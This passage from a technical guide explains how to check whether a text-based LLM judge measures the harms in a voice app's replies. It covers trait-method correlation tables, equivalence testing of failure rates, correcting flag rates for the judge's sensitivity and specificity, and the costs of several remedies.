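| Text-based: advice | (0.90) | | | |
| Text-based: hostility | 0.60 | (0.88) | | |
| Listeners: advice | 0.75 | 0.40 | (0.85) | |
| Listeners: hostility | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | (0.80) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistent each measure's results are when the tester repeats it. They should be the highest in the table. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) lists Campbell and Fiske's other rules. Measures of the same trait by two different methods should correlate clearly, and they should correlate more strongly than any two measures of different traits, even two that use the same method.

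Dangerous advice passes because its scores from the two methods have a correlation of 0.75, higher than any correlation between different harms. Hostility fails because its scores have a correlation of only 0.30. The text-based hostility score correlates more strongly with the text-based advice score (0.60) and with the listeners' ratings of dangerous advice (0.40) than with their ratings of hostility. Perhaps alarming words raise both of the judge's text-based scores.

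Something similar seems to happen with AI benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how 53 models ranked on 48 tests of capability and safety, then tried to predict which tests would produce similar rankings. If two tests both used a language-model judge, that strongly predicted similar rankings (coefficient 0.526). Once they accounted for this, knowing that two tests were supposed to measure the same thing no longer helped (−0.058).

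A second text-based judge is a poor check on the first. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* uses human ratings as its main standard because judges that work from text may share biases with the text models they rate.

Correlations don't reveal a change of scale, so the tester also has to compare the failure rates.

### Showing that two failure rates are equivalent

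Suppose the company wants to keep using transcripts to check for dangerous advice. In a random sample of 200 replies about medicines, the reference panel calls 50 dangerous. The text-based judge flags 45 of those and 7 of the other 150, so the failure rate is 25 percent according to the panel and 26 percent according to the judge. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the sample may be too small to detect a real one, so this result doesn't show that the two methods are equivalent.

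*PersonalAI 2.0* (2026) makes this mistake. It compared a language-model judge with human evaluators in 15 settings, found a significant difference in only one, and concluded that the judge was a reliable substitute.

*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends equivalence testing for such cases. The tester sets a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. The usual method is two one-sided tests, which is equivalent to checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

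For yes-or-no verdicts on the same outputs, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Here b is the number of replies that only the panel flagged, c is the number that only the judge flagged, and n is the total number of replies. If b is 5, c is 7 and n is 200, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points and the interval runs from −1.8 to 3.8 points. If the company had set a margin of 3 points, it couldn't claim equivalence, because the interval extends past the margin. With 600 replies and the same proportions, the interval would run from −0.6 to 2.6 points, and the company could claim equivalence.

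The company has to choose the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise it could look at the interval for 200 replies and then decide that 4 points is acceptable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculated its margins from its own data, and says that they show only how large an effect the data exclude. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) fixed its margin beforehand, at 0.30 on a five-point scale. After finding no significant difference in quality between pairs of texts, it tested the ratings against that margin, and they passed.

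*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) proposes basing the margin on how much human raters disagree. This is realistic, but risky for safety, since the less people agreed about a harm, the more of it a judge could miss. It would be better to base the margin on how many extra harmful replies would make the company delay the release.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) gives a formula for the sample size. If 6 percent of verdicts differ between the methods and the true failure rates are equal, the tester needs about 570 replies for an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence within 3 points. Halving the margin to 1.5 points takes four times as many replies. Replies from the same conversation resemble each other, so the numbers needed in practice are higher.

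### Correcting the failure rate

When a judge makes errors, the share of outputs that it flags isn't the share that is harmful. Sensitivity and specificity have their usual meanings here, the shares of harmful outputs flagged and of harmless ones passed. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the flag rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

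Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the text-based judge flags 12 percent of replies from each version of the app, and its specificity is 0.95 for both. It finds 90 percent of dangerous advice and 35 percent of hostile replies. About 82 percent of the old version's harmful replies are dangerous advice and the rest are hostile, so the judge's overall sensitivity is 0.8. Only 27 percent of the new version's harmful replies are dangerous advice, which lowers the sensitivity to 0.5.

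| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 12% | 12% |
| Sensitivity | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Corrected failure rate | 9.3% | 15.6% |

The two versions look equally safe, but the new one gives harmful replies about two thirds more often. Of 1,000 replies from the new version, 156 are harmful. The judge flags 78 of those and 42 harmless replies, 120 in total.

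*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the flag rate and the judge's error rates. With 1,000 scored replies per version and the ratings from the targeted sample, the interval would be roughly 5 to 14 percent for the old version and 8 to 23 percent for the new one. These ranges overlap, so the company can't yet say which version is worse or conclude that the new one is no worse.

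Most of the uncertainty here comes from the specificity, because most replies are harmless and a small error in the false-alarm rate affects all of them. Additional ratings should therefore go mainly to harmless replies. Lee and colleagues suggest first rating about ten outputs of each kind, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining ratings.

### When the correction fails

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is zero for a judge that flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often. When this divisor is close to zero, small errors in the ratings cause large errors in the corrected rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking the divisor before trusting any corrected rate.

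The judge's error rates also have to be measured on outputs from the generator being scored. If the company used the old version's sensitivity for both versions, the new version's corrected rate would be 9.3 percent instead of 15.6. In Fiedler's test of two models answering biology questions, one judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. A correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked the wrong one first with high confidence.

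A sensitivity estimate can go out of date even when each generator has its own. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the text judge's flag rate fell from 10 to 5 percent when harm in the developer's next model shifted from content to tone and likeness. Dividing 5 percent by the old sensitivity of 0.5 would give 10 percent, but the true rate was still 20 percent.

Very small counts also make estimates unreliable. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one estimate of specificity came from only three labels, and three of the four rates that depended on it fell below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged nothing, which is almost no evidence about the true rate when the judge misses most problems. It also warns against measuring sensitivity and the flag rate in different units, since sensitivity per conversation can't correct a flag rate per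 reply.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the rate of harm in a sample that people have rated. It then adjusts that rate according to how much more or less often the judge flags items in the full test set than in the sample. In Fiedler's simulations, it performed better with weak judges. Lee and colleagues object that its estimates are wrong if the rated sample differs from the test set. Drawing a fresh random sample from each version would mostly avoid that problem but require more ratings.

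*ScopeBench* (2026) reports corrected rates beside the uncorrected ones to check how much the judge's errors matter. That seems the right use for them. A corrected rate can be accurate while many individual verdicts are wrong, so it doesn't help anyone decide which replies to block.

### Remedies and their costs

The company can keep scoring dangerous advice from transcripts once it has enough replies to show equivalence. For hostility it has several options.

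| Remedy | Where it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the converter questions from the safety policy | Features that are easy to name, such as an injury or a weapon | More calls per output, and made-up answers |
| Add labels or descriptions of the voice | Judges that use written cues better than sound | Errors in the labels, and words that prejudge the harm |
| Score the originals directly | Harms with a large conversion loss | Slower scoring, and the direct judge's own errors |
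| Make a narrower claim | Any harm that the score can't measure | The harm remains unmeasured |

Before paying to add voice descriptions to every reply, the tester can check whether they help people detect hostility. A new group reads the transcripts with the descriptions. If they find 75 percent of the hostility, up from 40 percent with transcripts alone, the descriptions restore most of what the transcripts lost. If they find only 45 percent, a better judge won't make the descriptions useful. An image tester can do the same with captions that answer questions from the safety policy.

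Direct scoring found more hostility than caption-based scoring in the crossed comparison, 60 percent against 35 percent. The company might flag a reply if either judge flags it. But if the direct judge passes only 90 percent of harmless replies, and the two judges' false alarms are independent, false alarms per 1,000 harmless replies would rise from 50 with the caption-based judge alone to 145 with both. Somebody would have to listen to the flagged replies to remove the false alarms, or the measured failure rate would be too high. It might be cheaper to have people rate a random sample of replies for hostility instead of scoring it automatically.

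The company could easily make a narrower claim. It could say that the new version's words contain dangerous advice no more often than the old version's, and that it hasn't measured hostility in the voice. Readers tend to remember a headline but not its footnotes, so the name of the score should include this limit. For example, "transcript failure rate for medical advice" is harder to misread than "safety score".

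### When to repeat the check

Most of the cost is in the human ratings, and the company can reuse them when only the converter or the judge changes. It keeps the rated recordings, runs them through the new converter or judge, and recalculates the error rates. A supplier may update a model without announcing it, so it makes sense to rescore about 100 of the recordings every month.

The tester needs new recordings and ratings for each new version of the app, because the old recordings can't show how the new version does harm. The same is true if the company has trained the app to get a better score, in which case the tester should draw the new sample after the training and have people listen to many of the replies that the judge passed.
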